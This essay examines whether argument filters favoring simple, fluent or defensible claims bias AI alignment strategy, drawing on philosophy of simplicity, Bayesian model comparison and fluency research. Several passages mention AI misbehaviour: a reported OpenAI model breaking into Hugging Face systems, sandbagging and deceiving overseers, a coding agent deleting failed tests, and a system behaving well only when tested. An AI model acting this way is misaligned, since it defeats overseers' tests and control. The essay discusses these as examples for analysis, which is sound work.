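# Does favoring simple, defensible arguments bias alignment strategy toward wrong conclusions?

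## What "simple" and "defensible" mean, and what would count as bias

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and of keeping control of the systems where that fails. Such failures have already occurred. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior that it had seen in its models over the previous six months. Alignment strategy is the higher-level choice of which risks to work on and what to ask of developers and governments. One strategic question is whether anyone should limit how far AI may surpass people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026.

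Many of the risks at issue have not happened yet, or have happened only in mild forms, so strategists have to judge arguments rather than simply count past cases. There are more arguments than anyone has time to judge, so they use argument filters, which are formal or informal tests that determine which arguments people believe, fund, publish or act on. A popular filter favors arguments that are short, clear and hard to attack.

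The intuition in favor of simple arguments is that a long argument has more places to fail. For this reason, Logan Zoellner, in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, asks for arguments that fit into a sentence or two. The opposite intuition is that the truth need not be easy to defend. *Occam's Razor* (2016), a notebook page on the preference for simple theories, grants that nearly everyone has this preference but doubts that it has any merit.

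Both intuitions are hard to deny. Part of the trouble is that people on the two sides often mean different things by a "simple" argument.

### Five properties that people run together

The word "simplicity" is vague, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) complains in asking whether choosing a hypothesis for its simplicity leads to good decisions. In debates about AI risk at least five properties pass under that word or close to it:

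- A simple hypothesis is a claim about the world that posits few causes (simple by components) or allows few outcomes (simple by constraints).
- A short argument has few premises or steps, whatever the complexity of what it concludes.
- Fluency is how easy a statement or argument is to take in.
- Defensibility is how well an argument holds up when a critic attacks it with the evidence available now.
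- Legibility belongs to safety problems: a problem is legible if decision makers can recognize and understand it, a usage that comes from Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025).

Even the simple hypothesis is simple only by some measures. "Something unpredictable will go wrong" is simple by components, because it posits almost nothing, but complex by constraints, because it rules out almost nothing. Statisticians usually care about constraints. In the account that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives, a simpler model makes a narrower range of predictions. Philosophers draw a different distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, which means few and concise basic principles, from parsimony, which means few kinds of things in the world. Improving one often worsens the other. For example, when astronomers posited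 Neptune before anyone had seen it, they added a planet to the solar system but avoided making the laws of motion messier.

Counting is also harder than it looks. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* compares twelve rabbits with one deer and three rabbits as explanations for a damaged lawn. The first explanation has fewer kinds of animal, but the second has fewer animals. The count also depends on the vocabulary. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Similarly, "the system seeks power" names one cause if power-seeking is a single thing inside the system, but a dozen causes if the phrase is a label for a dozen unrelated habits.

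Scientists can therefore disagree about which of two hypotheses is simpler. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes an ongoing dispute about chimpanzees in which each side has a claim to parsimony. In the experiments, a human takes food away after seeing or hearing a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees learn to reach where the human cannot see. Skeptics say that the animals track behavior, which everyone already agrees they can do, and that no further ability is needed to explain the results. Defenders of chimpanzee mind reading answer that the skeptics need a new ad hoc story for each experiment, while a single ability to represent what others see would explain them all.

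The length of an argument is a separate matter, and page counts measure it badly. Two colleagues who share ten premises can settle in one sentence what a stranger needs eleven sentences to follow. As a commenter under Zoellner's post points out, leaving premises unstated does not make the conclusion more likely. Page counts also include explanatory sentences that the conclusion doesn't depend on. So it makes more sense to count the steps the conclusion needs, whether or not they are written down.

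Fluency depends on the reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré as saying that "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits." Endress (2022), in *In defense of epicycles*, offers some support from psychology. He argues from results on perception, learning and reasoning that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn and process, and that people prefer the "simpler" hypothesis only when it is also easier to process. If that is right, a reader's sense that an argument is simple is poor evidence that it is formally simple. Whether that sense is evidence of truth is a separate question, and Sober warns that the ease and beauty of simple theories do not show why simplicity should bear on truth.

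How defensible an argument is depends on when it is made and on what its defender can show. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, once reported that two blog posts setting out its case on AI risk took one author more than 70 hours, plus the time of many other people. The posts still gave only a broad outline, because the reasoning rested on many long conversations with experts. Such reasons may be good, but a critic who had only the two posts would still find plenty to attack.

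An argument can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a developer tests its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) one at a time, then releases thousands of them that exchange messages. Someone objects that the tests covered no interactions and the agents will interact, so failures may turn up that the tests could not have shown. The argument is short and easy to follow, but its subject is complicated, since such failures could combine many causes and take many forms. The bare conclusion is easy to defend because it claims so little, but the two premises don't show which failures to expect or how often. An official might also understand the whole argument and still not recognize a problem that needs action.

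Neptune is the reverse case. The hypothesis of one extra planet was simple, but the argument for it relied on long calculations that few people could follow. The argument was still very defensible, because anyone with a good telescope could check the predicted position.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) is about the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from data. That tendency is a different matter from which arguments people accept.

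### Where arguments meet a filter

Arguments about alignment pass through at least five kinds of filter: peer review, grant decisions, company priorities, policy briefings and forum debate. These filters do not all select for the same property.

Peer reviewers are scientists, and many scientists like simple theories. When 25 recent Nobel laureates in economics were asked about simplicity for a book on the subject, almost all replied that it played a role in their research and was desirable in economic theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Another study interviewed 40 scientists and found a wider range of attitudes. The laureates were describing their own research, not how they referee other people's, so their answers are only weak evidence about peer review.

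Policy briefings probably select most strongly for fluency and legibility, because an official may have only ten minutes and two pages. Forum debate favors defensible arguments because anyone can attack any claim, and it also favors short ones when participants won't read long posts.

In *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving explains that it does not require consensus for a grant because decisions that need compromise among many perspectives tend to come out "defensible and reasonable" and are less likely to have an extraordinarily large effect. It does not require conventional validation either, because it thinks demanding strong evidence would rule out most novel work. It deliberately loosens one filter on defensibility but keeps another, since it tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs" and does not fund a project if it is not sure what success would look like.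 ("Legible" here describes a grantee's results, which is not quite Wei Dai's sense.) A researcher with a well-founded worry but no idea yet what a solution would look like might get past the looser requirements on consensus and evidence and still be rejected for lacking a clear goal.

Companies have the most explicit filters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its version of April that year, has five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it fully:

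1. Plausible: it must be possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm.
2. Measurable: the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
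5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Severity and novelty concern the risk itself, but plausibility and measurability depend heavily on the state of knowledge, so a risk can fail them because nobody has yet worked out how the harm would happen or built a test for it. Sandbagging (an AI system performing differently in a safety test than in real use) and undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers, were among the capabilities that did not qualify. OpenAI put these in a second tier called Research Categories because, it said, they either needed more study before anyone could measure them rigorously, or caused no direct harm themselves but could weaken the safeguards against other harms.

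The second tier still has consequences, though more conditional ones, so it would be premature to call this a rejection. Under the same document, if a model reaches a high level of capability in a tracked area, the case for its safeguards has to hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine them that testers have found.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the decision with two events: an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability. The five criteria had probably not screened out the risk of such a break-in, since cybersecurity was one of the tracked areas and the 2025 text already discusses models that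 could get around sandboxes and monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports a different explanation from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. If that is right, OpenAI accepted the general argument about this risk but misjudged a particular model, which is a different failure from a biased filter.

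### What would count as bias

A filter that throws out most complex claims may be doing its job, if most complex claims have weak support. To show bias one has to compare claims that stand on an equal footing. A filter is biased against complexity when, at equal strength of evidence, it rejects true complex claims more often than true simple ones, and decisions change as a result. In symbols, with *s* for the strength of evidence, the first half of the definition is

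P(rejected | true, complex, *s*) > P(rejected | true, simple, *s*).

"Complex" can mean lacking any one of the five properties, and a filter may be biased with respect to one property but not another. "Strength of evidence", *s*, has to mean how probable the claim is given everything known, so if simplicity is sometimes a sign of truth, *s* already reflects that. Someone who lowers *s* because a claim is complex, and then penalizes the claim again at the filter, counts its complexity twice.

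A miss is a true risk claim that the filter rejects, and a false alarm is a false risk claim that it accepts. In a hypothetical example, a filter faces 100 simple and 100 complex risk claims. Each claim has a 50 percent probability given the evidence, and half of each group turn out to be true.

| Claims | True, accepted | True, rejected (misses) | False, accepted (false alarms) | False, rejected |
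|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simple | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 complex | 20 | 30 | 5 | 45 |

The filter misses 20 percent of the true simple risks and 60 percent of the true complex ones, so it meets the first half of the definition. But its total errors are similar, with 30 among the simple claims and 35 among the complex ones, so someone who checked only how often the filter is right would find little wrong. In the same table, 20 of the 25 false alarms come from the simple claims, which shows why a bias toward simplicity can produce too much alarm as well as too little.

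What counts as rejection depends on the filter's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes believing a simpler theory from adopting it as a working theory, and funders make a similar distinction when they pay for research on a risk they think improbable. Sober uses "razor of denial" for concluding that an unneeded cause is absent, and "razor of silence" for only declining to say that it is present. Silence is often the more careful choice for a scientist. But if a company will release a model unless someone has established a danger, silence about a risk can have the same effect as denial.

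The clause about decisions excludes trivial cases. If a company puts a complicated risk in a less important category but applies the same safeguards it would have applied anyway, the label hasn't changed any decision. The case meets the clause if, because of the label, nobody builds a test for the risk and the model ships without one.

Under this definition, the rejected claims can be either alarming or reassuring. "Operators can always switch the machine off" is a simple reassurance. A more complicated one might be that several imperfect safeguards fail in different ways and so are reliable together, which takes pages to establish and gives a critic many points to attack. A filter that favors simple arguments could reject that one while accepting a two-line argument for expecting catastrophe, leaving the people who rely on the filter more frightened than the evidence warrants.

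## Deciding when a simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true

People clearly like simple explanations, but there is dispute over whether they are right to. If simple hypotheses are true more often than complicated ones, someone who favors them is partly responding to evidence. The arguments on this question apply to simple hypotheses but not to short arguments, whose reliability depends on how probable their premises are.

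### Simplicity as a basic sign of truth

The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth. He calls this "an ultimate a priori epistemic principle", meaning that people can know it without observation and cannot derive it from anything more basic.

*Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes the claim that the simplest of several competing theories is most probably true only if they have equal scope, make the observations equally probable and fit equally well with background knowledge. Rival claims about AI rarely meet these conditions. For example, "future systems will do as their developers ask" and "future systems will learn to fool their overseers" differ in scope, and people disagree about how well each fits what they know about training.

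In *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, Swinburne (2011) says a theory is simple if it posits few entities, few kinds of entity and few properties, connected by few laws with simple mathematics. He adds that we should prefer the theory that makes the overall picture of the world simplest, even if it is not the simplest theory of its own narrow subject. So even on his view, comparing the simplicity of two claims about one AI system isn't enough. "It made a random mistake" might be the simplest account of one conversation but fit poorly with the simplest account of how the system behaves everywhere.

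The main motivation for favoring simpler hypotheses is that infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points but differ on where the eleventh will fall. Scientists still choose among such theories, so something besides fit must guide their choice.

That shows that scientists need some preference, but not that preferring simplicity leads to truth. Kelly (2007) argues in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* that we don't need the principle if we already know the truth is simple, and have no right to assume it is simple if we don't. The notebook page *Occam's Razor* goes further and calls the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true "flat-out contradicted by experience", though it doesn't list the experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that an a priori defense of simplicity can be hard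 to distinguish from no defense at all, which seems true of Swinburne's.

### Giving simpler laws a head start

According to Sober's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested a more mathematical version of the idea in 1921, in which simpler equations get higher prior probabilities. A prior probability is the one that someone assigns before seeing the data. Jeffreys later proposed that a law written as a differential equation should have a prior of 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. "The object stays where it is" is ds/dt = 0, so *k* = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the prior is 1/8. "The object moves at constant velocity" is d²s/dt² = 0, so *k* = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the prior is 1/16.

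The philosopher Karl Popper objected that assignments like these contradict the axioms of probability, and this pair shows why. An object at rest has a constant velocity of zero, so whenever the first law holds, the second does too, and the first can't be more probable. Popper's point also applies to straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, since each is a parabola, *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², with *c* = 0.

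Jeffreys's defenders can redefine the parabolas to exclude *c* = 0, which makes the two hypotheses mutually exclusive and removes the contradiction. But this does not explain why "*c* is exactly zero" should get more probability than all the other values of *c* together. Popper thought it should get less. He thought scientists should start with the straight line because it is easier to refute, which is a reason to test it early but not to believe it.

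"AI agents will fail by gaming their tests" rules out more possibilities than "AI agents will fail somehow". That makes it simpler in the sense of being more constrained, but it can't be more probable.

*When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer 2009) examines two further reasons for favoring simple theories before seeing the evidence. One is that every phenomenon has a simplest possible theory but no most complicated one. If complexity comes in levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probabilities of the levels must add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink toward zero. They could shrink from the start, as in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but they could also rise until level 40 and only then fall. The argument therefore gives no reason to think level 2 more probable than level 20.

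The other reason is that there are more complex theories than simple ones. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be simple or complex, and there are 2 simple theories and 50 complex ones. On average, each simple theory then has a 25 percent chance of being true and each complex one has a 1 percent chance, even though nobody has assumed that the world is simple. Kelly considers this argument circular, because giving the two groups equal probability already favors each simple theory. If all 52 theories were equally likely, each would have a chance of just under 2 percent.

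Even if one accepts the equal shares, the argument supports less than it seems to. Each complex theory can be unlikely while there is still a 50 percent chance that one of them is true. Someone who reviews detailed scenarios of AI failure one by one could easily dismiss them all because each is unlikely.

### Simple in which language?

All these proposals need a measure of simplicity, and the measure depends on the language in which the hypotheses are stated. The standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is first observed before some future time *t* and is green, or is first observed at *t* or later and is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colors. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so these observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". In English, the first hypothesis is clearly simpler. But in a language whose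 basic color words are "grue" and "bleen", it becomes "all emeralds are grue if first observed before *t* and bleen otherwise", which is more complex than the second.

Suppose an AI system has behaved well in every test. The results fit both "it behaves well" and "it behaves well until release and badly afterwards". The second sounds contrived, but "it does whatever its graders reward" is also a short description, and it predicts much the same change in behavior if the graders are only there during testing.

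The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a partial answer from information theory. Some measures of simplicity become independent of the language as the amount of data grows. Roughly, changing languages lengthens the description of a hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, the length of a dictionary for translating one language into the other. That extra length hardly matters when a hypothesis has to account for a million observations, but with only five it can determine which hypothesis counts as simpler.

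### How data can favor the simpler hypothesis

Data can favor a simple hypothesis even if it was no more probable than its rival in advance. For example, one hypothesis might be that a coin is fair, and another that it has some unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally probable in advance (a uniform prior). The second hypothesis has one adjustable parameter, the chance of heads, while the first has none.

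Toss the coin 10 times. If it is fair, the probability of *h* heads is C(10, *h*)/2¹⁰, where C(10, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which tosses land heads. If the bias is unknown, one has to average over all its possible values:

P(*h* | unknown bias) = ∫₀¹ C(10, *h*) *p*^*h* (1 − *p*)^(10−*h*) d*p* = 1/11.

The second hypothesis therefore gives each of the 11 possible results the same probability, about 0.091.

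| Heads | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | The result favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 | fair coin, 2.7 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.117 | 0.091 | fair coin, 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.044 | 0.091 | unknown bias, 2.1 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.0098 | 0.091 | unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 |

With 5 heads, the flexible hypothesis can fit the data exactly as well as the simple one by setting the bias to 0.5, but it still loses because it spread its probability over results that did not happen. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian or automatic Occam's razor. With 9 heads, the fair-coin hypothesis loses because it concentrated its probability near 5 heads. The ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the observed result is called the Bayes factor, and it multiplies whatever odds a person held before the tosses.

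*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) applies the same calculation to a falling ball. It compares the usual law, in which height depends on time and time squared, with a law that adds a time-cubed term. Four measurements favor the usual law by about 120 to 1. Most of that comes from the third measurement, because the first two had nearly determined the usual law's two unknown numbers but left the other law's predictions vague.

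The size of the effect depends on the prior for the extra parameter. Fowlie gets 120 to 1 by assuming that the cubic term could be large. If the term can only be tiny, the same measurements barely distinguish the laws. If the coin's unknown bias must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, then 5 heads favors the fair coin by only about 1.02 to 1.

Kelly's charge of circularity also applies here. Someone who begins with even odds between the two coin hypotheses has put half the probability on one exact value, 0.5. That is sensible for a coin, because coins are nearly symmetrical disks, but nobody would do it for a thumbtack. So a fact about coins justifies the simple hypothesis, and Sober thinks that simple hypotheses are generally justified by facts about the subject in this way.

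### Silence, denial and local knowledge

Sober holds that parsimony counts in a hypothesis's favor only when background assumptions about the subject make it count, and that assumptions useful in one field may be useless in another. Steel (2016), reviewing Sober's book in *Ockham's Razors*, explains that on the account Sober uses most, data E favor a simple hypothesis S over a complex one C if and only if P(E | S) > P(E | C). Anyone who appeals to simplicity has to show that this inequality holds in the case at hand.

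An example in Huemer's paper shows how easily a preference for simpler hypotheses can fail. Suppose your lamp and your computer go off at the same moment. A power failure, which is one cause, is clearly more likely than two causes, a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash. Now suppose you left both on, went away for six months and came back to find both off. A power failure is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to be happening when you return, whereas the bulb and the computer had six months in which to fail. If power failures are in progress 0.1 percent of the time, and each device has an independent 50 percent chance of failing within six months, the evidence favors two separate causes by 250 to 1.

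Huemer thinks it would be arbitrary to consider the power failure any more probable here because it is simple. Swinburne could reply that his principle covers only hypotheses that predict the evidence equally well, which these two do not, so the example doesn't refute him. But it does show that his principle isn't needed to explain why the simple hypothesis is appealing in the original story.

Sober's two razors need different support. Suppose cause A is enough to explain an event, and someone proposes that B was also at work. Applying the razor of silence means leaving B out without denying it. This needs no special assumptions, because P(A) ≥ P(A and B) for any A and B. Applying the razor of denial means claiming that B was absent, which does need further assumptions. P(A and not B) is greater than P(A and B) only if P(B | A) is below one half, and this doesn't follow from the fact that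 A explains the event. In psychology, the behaviorist B. F. Skinner used the razor of silence when he argued that psychologists could do without claims about inner states, but did not deny that such states exist. C. Lloyd Morgan used the razor of denial. His canon was not to credit animals with higher mental faculties when lower ones would explain their behavior, and he meant that the higher faculties are absent. He supported this with a substantive assumption, since he thought it followed from Darwin's theory of evolution.

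Suppose an AI coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. That training rewarded the agent for finishing without failed tests is enough to explain this. A reviewer who claims only what is needed to explain the deletion will not add that the agent hides its intentions from its overseers. But the reviewer needs some evidence about concealment before claiming that there is none.

A case from biology shows why the difference matters. Darwin and Wallace explained the distribution of species by natural selection and the gradual migration of plants and animals. Rival theorists added vanished land bridges, and in the 1950s Léon Croizat made shifts in the earth's crust the main cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Darwin–Wallace theory more parsimonious and notes that its rivals were not clearly better on the evidence of the time. Biologists who denied that continents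 move were wrong, but those who said nothing about it avoided that mistake.

### Accurate predictions from false models

Sometimes people do not need the true hypothesis, only one that predicts well. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how the number of parameters bears on that goal. His criterion is

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *L* is the probability that the model gives the data once its parameters have their best-fitting values. Lower is better. For large samples, and up to a constant, AIC estimates how badly the fitted model will predict new data from the same source. It does not estimate the probability that the model is true.

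The coin data are too few for AIC to be reliable, but they show how it works. After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the fair-coin model scores 2.8 and the unknown-bias model 4.8 (lower is better), because the extra parameter adds a 2-point penalty without improving the fit. After 9 heads, the scores are 9.3 and 3.9, because the extra parameter now improves the fit by more than the penalty.

The Bayesian Information Criterion, BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *n* is the number of observations, penalizes each parameter more heavily than AIC does. If a coin lands heads 535 times in 1,000 tosses, allowing for an unknown bias lowers −2 ln *L* by 4.9 compared with assuming a fair coin. That exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 for the extra parameter but not BIC's penalty of 6.9, so AIC selects the unknown bias and BIC selects the fair coin. Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster see no conflict, because in their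 view AIC is for finding hypotheses that predict accurately and BIC is for finding hypotheses that are probably true. If so, someone who asks which hypothesis the data support must first decide which of these they want.

In *Sober as a Judge*, Belot questions whether the success of AIC shows that simplicity matters at all. Cross-validation leaves out one data point, fits the model to the rest, checks how well the fitted model predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point. For large data sets and a wide class of problems, it selects the same models as AIC without counting parameters. Belot concludes that the relevance of simplicity to prediction is "not proven". That may be too severe, but where there is plenty of data, one can test a complicated model's predictions directly and doesn't need to ask how simple it is.

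The record of complicated models has also improved. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, *PNAS*, January 2025) reviews when parsimony helps and is a source of the distinction between simplicity by components and simplicity by constraints. The two often go together, because each new adjustable part lets a model fit more outcomes, but a model can have one without the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged matter, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions.

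According to Dubova and colleagues, simple models predict well when the assumptions that simplify them are correct. If most new drugs do nothing, "no effect" is a good starting assumption for an untested one. But aspirin is known to act on the body in several ways, so a model that expects multiple side effects may predict better than one that expects none. Simple models also predict about as well as complex ones in some messy subjects. For instance, there is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models with a few important variables.

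A more surprising result is double descent, in which adding parameters first makes predictions worse and then better again. In one illustration, statisticians fit polynomials to noisy data from a cubic curve. The degree-3 polynomial predicts well and the degree-20 one badly, as expected, but a degree-1,000 polynomial also predicts well. The likely reason is that the fitting procedure favors smooth curves by default, a constraint that the number of parameters doesn't reflect. It is still unclear how well such models predict in entirely new settings.

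Dubova and colleagues also describe a computer simulation in which scientists who started with wrong models of their world learned more from randomly chosen experiments than from experiments chosen using those models. If that holds outside the simulation, a funder who pays only for tests chosen using the current simple theory may be slow to discover that the theory is wrong.

### The straightest path to the truth

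Kelly defends the preference for simple theories without claiming that simplicity indicates truth. He asks how an investigator should guess when later discoveries may overturn any guess. He counts the investigator's false answers and retractions (answers taken back), and considers how late the retractions come.

*Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (Fitzpatrick 2013) illustrates this with the emeralds. Suppose either all emeralds are green or they are grue with some unknown switching date. An investigator who says "green" until a blue emerald turns up will retract at most once. Another who starts with "grue, switching in 2050" may have to retract when emeralds are still green in 2051, and again if a blue one turns up in 2070. The second investigator might guess the right date, but would have to retract more often in the worst case.

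Kelly proves a general version, in which an investigator has to work out which effects are real. He defines an effect as something that never shows up if it isn't real but can show up arbitrarily late if it is. A strategy is efficient exactly when the investigator never names an effect before seeing it and keeps the simplest answer for as long as it remains the simplest. Every other strategy has a worse worst case at every level of complexity.

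The theorem doesn't assume that the truth is simple, but it is only about worst cases, as Kelly acknowledges. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that an effect will appear within a year, and that otherwise it never will. An investigator who starts with "no effect" expects 0.6 retractions, while one who starts with "there is an effect" and drops it if none appears within the year expects 0.4.

Fitzpatrick's objection is more serious. Airline passengers need some confidence that the accepted theory of aerodynamics will hold tomorrow, and knowing that it came from a method that will eventually reach the truth with few changes of mind doesn't help them. Steel thinks Sober dismisses Kelly too quickly, and *Occam's Razor* is also sympathetic to Kelly, although it finds Kelly's definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling so far. Kelly's result seems best as advice on which hypothesis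 to try first, but it doesn't establish how much to trust that hypothesis in the meantime.

### Where there is little data to fit

Claims about future AI systems differ from coin tosses in an obvious way, because most of the relevant data do not exist yet. Philosophers have faced a similar problem for longer. Many of them prefer physicalism, the view that mental states are ultimately physical, to dualism, the view that they are something further, partly because physicalism is simpler. Huemer asks whether any of the standard justifications for parsimony supports this, and finds that none does:

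- Scientists have a record of success with simple theories, but philosophers have no comparable record.
- The argument that probabilities must shrink as complexity grows needs an endless series of ever more complex theories. Physicalism and dualism are two of about four answers to one question.
- The argument from numbers needs more complex theories than simple ones. Here there are three theories with one basic kind of thing (physicalism, idealism and neutral monism) and one with two kinds.
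- The Bayesian razor needs data that the simple theory could have failed to fit. Physicalists can adjust their view to fit any correlation between brain and mind, just as dualists can, and nobody has yet made the observations that would favor physicalism.

Huemer allows that someone might find another justification, or another philosophical dispute where one of these justifications works. Sober accepts some appeals to parsimony in philosophy. But the last item in the list is hard to overcome, because a simple theory gains support when its predictions could have failed but didn't, and it has no such support before the data arrive.

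Suppose an AI system passes 50 safety tests. "It is safe" predicts this with certainty. "It misbehaves carelessly, with a 10 percent chance of getting caught in each test" gives it a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so the tests favor safety over careless misbehavior by nearly 200 to 1. But "it misbehaves only when it can tell that nobody is testing it" also predicts 50 passes with certainty. The tests can't distinguish that hypothesis from safety, however much simpler "it is safe" may sound. Someone who still thinks safety is more probable needs another reason, such as evidence that the system can't recognize tests. The same standard applies to alarming claims. "Any sufficiently capable system will seek power" is simple, but its simplicity doesn't count in its favor until it makes a prediction that could have failed.

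The other justifications are not much stronger. AIC assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old, but a new training method or a wider release can change the source. Simple scientific theories have succeeded largely in fields like physics, and Fowlie quotes the biologist Francis Crick's warning that Occam's razor "can be a very dangerous implement in biology". Trained AI systems may be more like organisms in this respect, since developers shape them by repeated selection and adjustment instead of designing each part. The argument from numbers still applies, but only against particular detailed scenarios, not the whole group of them.

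Sober's approach carries over best because it allows simplicity to count wherever someone can supply the background knowledge. Suppose five developers adopt the same training method, and within months agents from all five start deleting failed tests. A shared cause would make this pattern much more probable than five unrelated accidents would. But Sober warns against confusing evidence that there is a common cause with evidence about what it is. The pattern would be evidence that something in the training method caused the behavior, but it wouldn't show that the agents had acquired a general drive for power.

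Research on small neural networks gives some reason to expect that a trained network has learned something simple, provided the result holds for far larger systems. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, showing them 64 of the 128 possible cases and testing them on the rest. Even before training, networks with random settings computed a given simple function far more often than a given complex one. Networks with a strong bias toward simple functions did well when the target function was simple and badly when it was very complex.

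This could be reassuring, but it could also be worrying. On three sample targets, the strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, which suggests that a system might learn a cruder rule than its developers intended. Simplicity here meant how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list of a network's outputs, and a rule that is simple in that sense need not be short in English.

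Kelly's advice is still good for planning experiments on AI systems, since a researcher who starts from the simplest hypothesis can drop it when an unexpected effect appears. But his calculation counts only retractions and leaves out the damage done by acting on a wrong hypothesis. An investigator who finds a blue emerald only has to change their mind once, but for a company that releases a system on the hypothesis that it is safe, the first contrary observation may be a disaster.

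## Correcting for how easy an argument is to follow

People tend to find a claim more believable when it is easy to take in. Psychologists have mostly studied this by changing something irrelevant to the claim, such as the color of the letters. If readers' belief changes, they have responded to something other than evidence. The effect is real but often small, and some of its best-known demonstrations have not held up in later studies.

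### From a feeling of ease to a judgment of truth

The usual explanation is that people notice, if only vaguely, how easy a statement is to process and, unless they know where the ease came from, treat it as a sign that the statement is familiar or true.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out well against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often. The effect was small, with the two averages differing by 0.13 standard deviations (*d* = 0.13). If scores follow bell curves, a random score for the clearly visible statements would be higher than a random score for the others about 54 percent of the time.

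*Is it all about the feeling?* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021) tested the second step by telling some participants, falsely, that hidden images shown between the statements could affect their feelings. These participants were less inclined to believe statements they had seen before, presumably because they had another explanation for the pleasant feeling of ease.

People can also learn to treat difficulty as a sign of truth. Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025), in *Processing of veracity cues*, describe an experiment in which participants practiced on statements where the hard-to-read ones tended to be true, and afterwards leaned toward believing such statements. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the link between ease and perceived truth harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color.

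Trusting an argument more because it is easy to follow isn't always a mistake. People who understand a subject well can often explain it clearly, so clear writing may be weak evidence of a competent author. In the experiments, ease isn't evidence of competence because the researchers assign it without regard to truth. Public debate falls between these cases. A skilled writer can make a bad argument easy to follow, and now that anyone can ask an AI system to polish a draft, clear prose is weaker evidence of the author's understanding than it used to be.

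### Which effects have held up

The evidence is strongest for repetition. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements and later judge a second list that mixes repeats with new statements. They rate the repeats as truer. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies and found an effect of about *d* = 0.5 between repeated and new statements, and about 0.4 between people's first and second ratings of the same statements.

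*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, and correcting for this gave an estimate of *g* = 0.37 (*g* is nearly the same measure as *d*). Earlier experiments had shown that the illusory truth effect survives when participants earn money for accuracy or know the relevant facts.

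The effect seems to depend heavily on what people do when they first read a statement. In studies where participants judged each statement's truth on first reading, the effect was only 0.10 and might be zero. It was 0.42 where they did an unrelated task and 0.47 where they simply read. Warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, but signs that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average. The benefit of judging early may fade after about two days.

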